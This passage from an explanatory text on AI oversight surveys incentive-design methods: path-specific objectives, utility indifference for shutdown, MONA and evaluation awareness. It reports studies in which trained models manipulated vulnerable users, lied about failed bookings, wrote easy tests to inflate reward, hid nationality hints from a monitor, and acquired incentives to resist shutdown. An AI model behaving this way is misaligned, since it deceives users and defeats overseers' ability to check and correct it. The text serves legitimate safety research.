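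How much this recognition affects what models do is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed safety-relevant behaviour by artificially raising or lowering test awareness, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Schoen and colleagues added or removed statements in a model's reasoning that it was under evaluation, which changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning is not a reliable way to check whether it has.

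*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were abilities that varied independently. A classifier that detects recognition therefore can't establish that the model can act on it. The paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

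## Objectives that do not reward influence over the overseer

The coding system could raise the value of a large change from -20 to +80 by reassuring its overseer before submitting it, whether or not the change was any good. Developers can try to remove this incentive by scoring the system as if its acts had no effect on her standards. This would deliberately restore act-state independence for her standards only, and the system's acts could still affect everything else.

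### What models learn from feedback they can influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate the users who rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

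Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the ticket-booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

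In these first experiments every user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which each user's background information hinted at whether the user was easily led. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A system that tracks dependence would behave this way, since it gains only by influencing evaluators whose ratings it can change. This targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

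The remedies they tried worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them.

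None of the users were real, and the authors admit that the setting about harmful advice is unrealistic, but they found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. More recent evidence suggests a weaker effect in the preference models that developers use to train assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each message and selected the one that a preference model scored highest. Even when better replies were available, the highest-scoring reply was sometimes one that could disempower the user, for instance by making a value judgement for her. But the preference model did not favour such replies as strongly as raw user ratings would suggest.

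Telling a model that it is being graded seems to matter much less than what the grading rewards. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that restating a model's existing objective in the prompt barely changed how much it manipulated others. The paper distinguishes these reminders from incentives that change the payoffs, such as a penalty in a bargaining task. Systems may also try to learn about their evaluator without being prompted to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

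Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that penalising manipulation would not be enough. A system that benefits from changing its programmers' beliefs still benefits after they add the penalty, so it has a reason to look for methods their definition of manipulation doesn't cover. The booking model's switch from lying to discouragement is a small example. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has this incentive.

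### Holding the overseer fixed

One way to do this is to assign each change the probability that the overseer would accept it without reassurance, which is 0.4 for a large change and 0.6 for a small one.

| | Value with actual acceptance | Value with acceptance held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | -20 | -20 |
| Small change | +2 | +2 |
| Reassurance, then large change | +80 | -20 |
| Reassurance, then small change | +8 | +2 |

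In the last column, reassurance gains the system nothing, and the system does worse if reassurance takes any effort. The system's best plan is to submit the small change. The calculation leaves out only the effect of reassurance. It still uses a different probability for each size of change, so it does not mistakenly value the large change at +20.

Developers could try to put this into practice by training a reward model on the overseer's judgements before the system can influence her, and then freezing it. Every later change would be scored by her original standards. However, a shift in her standards may also affect how many tasks she gives the system. Suppose that she assigns ten small changes instead of one after being reassured. If the frozen model scores each change at +2, the total rises from +2 to +20, so reassuring her is still worth up to 18 units of effort. To remove this incentive,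 the developers would also have to calculate the number of tasks as if she had not been reassured.

### Cutting a path in the diagram

A causal influence diagram helps to find such gaps. It is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, with special symbols for the agent's decisions and its utility. In the coding example, one chain of arrows runs from reassurance to the overseer's trust, then to acceptance, and then to the system's utility. Another runs from her trust to the number of tasks and then to utility. The size of the change also affects acceptance, but not through her trust.

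*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if it could change its utility by controlling that variable separately from the rest of its act. A diagram allows the incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Both chains through the overseer's trust meet this condition.

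Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose calculating the agent's objective as if the arrows into such a variable were missing. They intend this for "delicate" parts of the world, where deliberate influence can easily do harm and it is hard to specify a reward. A user's political beliefs are an example, since designers may think it wrong to rank them at all. If Z is the delicate part and d is some default act, the value of an act a becomes

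V(a) = E[U(a, Z_d)],

where Z_d is the value Z would have had if the agent had done d. The act keeps its effects on everything else, except those that pass through Z. If the default is to submit a change without reassurance, the overseer's trust stays at its usual level and she assigns one task, so the large change is worth -20 and the small one +2 whether or not the system reassures her.

The designer has to estimate Z_d. The most principled way is to simulate what would happen under a policy she trusts. She can also use a rule for how Z normally changes, or assume that Z stays at its present value. Whichever she uses, the estimate must not depend on what the agent does, because otherwise the incentive would return.

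In a simple test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where he is, so it takes the long path. But if it sometimes acts at random and pushes him in by accident, it then takes the short path.

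Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think this flexibility is often desirable, because the agent can respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause. It is less attractive with an overseer. If the designer keeps trust at its present value, a system that finds the overseer already too trusting will submit the large change and expect +80. The designer could prevent this by keeping the overseer's original standards permanently, but the system would then ignore any good reasons the overseer has since found to be less strict.

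Their other experiment simulates a recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, and it did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some change. Removing an incentive to influence people therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless. They call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove.

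The method also requires a correct diagram. A designer who forgets that trust affects the number of tasks will leave in place the incentive this effect creates. When the problem has more than one step, she usually cannot measure an act's effect along selected paths by experiment, so she needs a simulation or further assumptions.

### When changing the overseer's mind is legitimate

In the earlier example, the system improves its work, instead of flattering its overseer, until 90 per cent of its large changes are sound. If developers hold the probability of acceptance at 0.4, the objective does not reward this improvement. They do better to hold only the overseer's original standards fixed and ask whether she would have accepted the improved change by those standards. If she would accept every sound change and no others, a large change is worth 0.9 × 100 - 0.1 × 100 = +80, so the system has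 a reason to improve its work.

But some useful acts improve only the overseer's understanding. She may reject a sound change because she doesn't know the method it uses, and a clear explanation would correct her mistake without altering the code. An objective that ignores every effect that passes through her beliefs rewards neither the explanation nor the flattery. Soares and colleagues describe a related case in which an AI takes extra care to ensure that a new subsystem will accept correction. The extra care may help convince the programmers that they don't need to shut the AI down, but it isn't manipulation.

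Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The diagram can show that an explanation works by changing the overseer's beliefs, but not whether it changes them for good reasons. A cautious designer could treat all the overseer's beliefs as delicate, but this would make the system somewhat less useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a designer can always make an agent indifferent to chosen parts of the world. In the extreme case, the designer deletes all utilities from the agent's planning model, but the agent's behaviour then has no connection to the goal she gave it.

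### Making both outcomes equally valuable

The methods so far replace the probabilities that the system could influence. Utility indifference keeps those probabilities and adjusts the payoffs so that the system gains nothing by influencing the probabilities. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. The AI might try to take control of the explosives or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the detonation.

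Soares and colleagues study a milder version with a shutdown button. The system first chooses an act a, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and finally the system acts again. If p(a) is the probability that they press it, v(a) the value of continuing to work, and c the value of shutting down when told to, then

U(a) = (1 - p(a)) × v(a) + p(a) × c.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The system can change this probability to 0.1 or 0.9 by misleading them, but either deception reduces the value of continuing to 9.

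| Value of shutting down (c) | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth too little, the system gives up some value to prevent it, and if it is worth too much, the system gives up some value to bring it about. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. In this simple model, they remove both incentives by setting c to 10, the most the system could get by continuing. The act still changes the probability of a press, but that no longer affects the system's expected payoff.

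Making the system indifferent to the overseer's decision suits a shutdown button better than a verdict on the system's work. If acceptance and rejection brought the same reward, the system would have no reason to submit anything worth accepting. Developers could instead make it indifferent to how closely the overseer checks. Suppose she announces the level of checking before the system chooses a change. Under a light check, which passes 70 per cent of changes, its best choice is a large change worth +40. Under a close check, which passes 30 per cent, its best choice is a small change worth -4. Adding 44 to its reward whenever she announces a close check makes both levels worth 40, so the system gains nothing by persuading her to choose the light one. The added reward doesn't depend on what the system then submits, so it still prefers a small change under a close check.

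Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use a similar payment when people replace an agent's reward function. They also show how to replace an event that the agent can influence with an "unriggable" one, whose probability is the same under every policy. In their example, a robot is meant to give wristbands to concert visitors who are old enough to drink, and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are old enough, and the robot can judge this from their looks with two-thirds accuracy. People check 1 per cent of visitors and fine the robot 1 for each mistake. The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it goes by looks, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

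The remedy is to reward each drink according to whether the visitor would have received a wristband if the robot had checked every visitor's identity card. Handing out extra wristbands can't change what would have happened in that case, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults. But its reward no longer depends on who actually has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this makes the method unsuitable if people want to use the event to control the agent. A coding system scored by what its overseer would have decided may likewise have no reason to respect her actual decision.

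In another version, serving a visitor a drink affects the robot's reward only if a person happened to check that visitor's identity card. Because the robot usually can't tell which visitors were checked, it behaves as if they all were. Developers could use random code audits in the same way, but only if the system can't influence the auditor or which code is selected.

Even a correctly indifferent system has no reason to protect its overseer's control. Suppose the shutdown button is broken, and repairing it would reduce the value of continuing from 10 to 9.9. With c = 10 and a 0.5 chance that the programmers press the working button, repairing it is worth 9.95 and leaving it broken is worth 10. Soares and colleagues want a system that repairs safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken, and that builds only subsystems people can also shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept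 that actively helping people correct the system goes beyond indifference. The compensating reward can also be set wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which this reward equals the value the system would expect once it has reached the point where people can shut it down. The system may still benefit from avoiding that point, or from turning itself into an agent without a shutdown button.

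### Rewarding one step at a time

Reassurance pays because the system gets its reward later, when it submits the change. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that does not credit an act with later rewards. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an act a in situation s to maximise

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

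whereas MONA maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the act will be. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

Suppose the system reassures the overseer in one step, which takes 1 unit of effort, and submits a change in the next. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the plan to reassure her and submit a large change is worth 80 - 1 = +79. Under MONA, the first step gets -1 plus her approval of the reassurance itself. If she sees no use in it, the system learns to skip it. But if the system puts the reassurance and the change in the same message, they are a single step, which is worth +79 under both methods. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the current approval.

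The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high. But its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

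In another environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't notice. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality. In the remaining environment, a simple grid, the ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, and the MONA agent did not.

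The approval must not depend on what happens after the act. When it depended on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model learned to pass hints to the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Oesterheld likewise advises that an overseer who wants her own judgement to guide an agent should score the act before she observes its results.

These were small demonstrations with Gemini 1.5 Flash models and a grid world. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve. The method also works less well when an overseer can't recognise a good plan. For example, MONA would be unlikely to teach a system to play the winning move that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend the method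 for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

Short-horizon training may also not be enough if developers choose between finished systems. In the recommender simulation, each system learned which articles users would click, and the simulation periodically replaced the worst systems with copies of the best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied their path-specific objective to the score that decided which systems to copy. If a company trains several coding systems with MONA but keeps the one with the most accepted changes after a year, it may similarly select a system that happens to make its overseers less strict.

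### Forecasts that leave no path to cut

All these methods deal with what the system's acts cause. If the overseer has already chosen how much to check, using tests that forecast the system's behaviour, the system's present act does not causally affect her choice, but an EDT agent will still treat the act as evidence about it.

In the earlier case, the overseer chose light checking if tests, which are right 75 per cent of the time, forecast that the system would keep full logs. A small change is worth +4 under a light check and -4 under a close one. An EDT agent therefore expects 0.75 × 4 - 0.25 × 4 = +2 if it keeps logs and -2 if it doesn't, so it would give up to 4 units to keep them, even if nobody ever reads them. Holding the level of checking at its default value in the score does not remove this reason to keep logs, because the default also depends on the forecast, and the agent's act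 is evidence about the forecast.

A related problem is that the designer has to choose between EDT and CDT before she can calculate, for a fixed overseer, what each change would be worth without reassurance. If the overseer sees the size of a change before deciding how closely to check it, the chances of acceptance without reassurance are 0.4 and 0.6 under both theories. If the overseer has decided in advance, a designer who follows EDT would still use these figures, but one who follows CDT would use the same probability of a close check for both sizes, which favours the large change whenever that probability is below 0.5.
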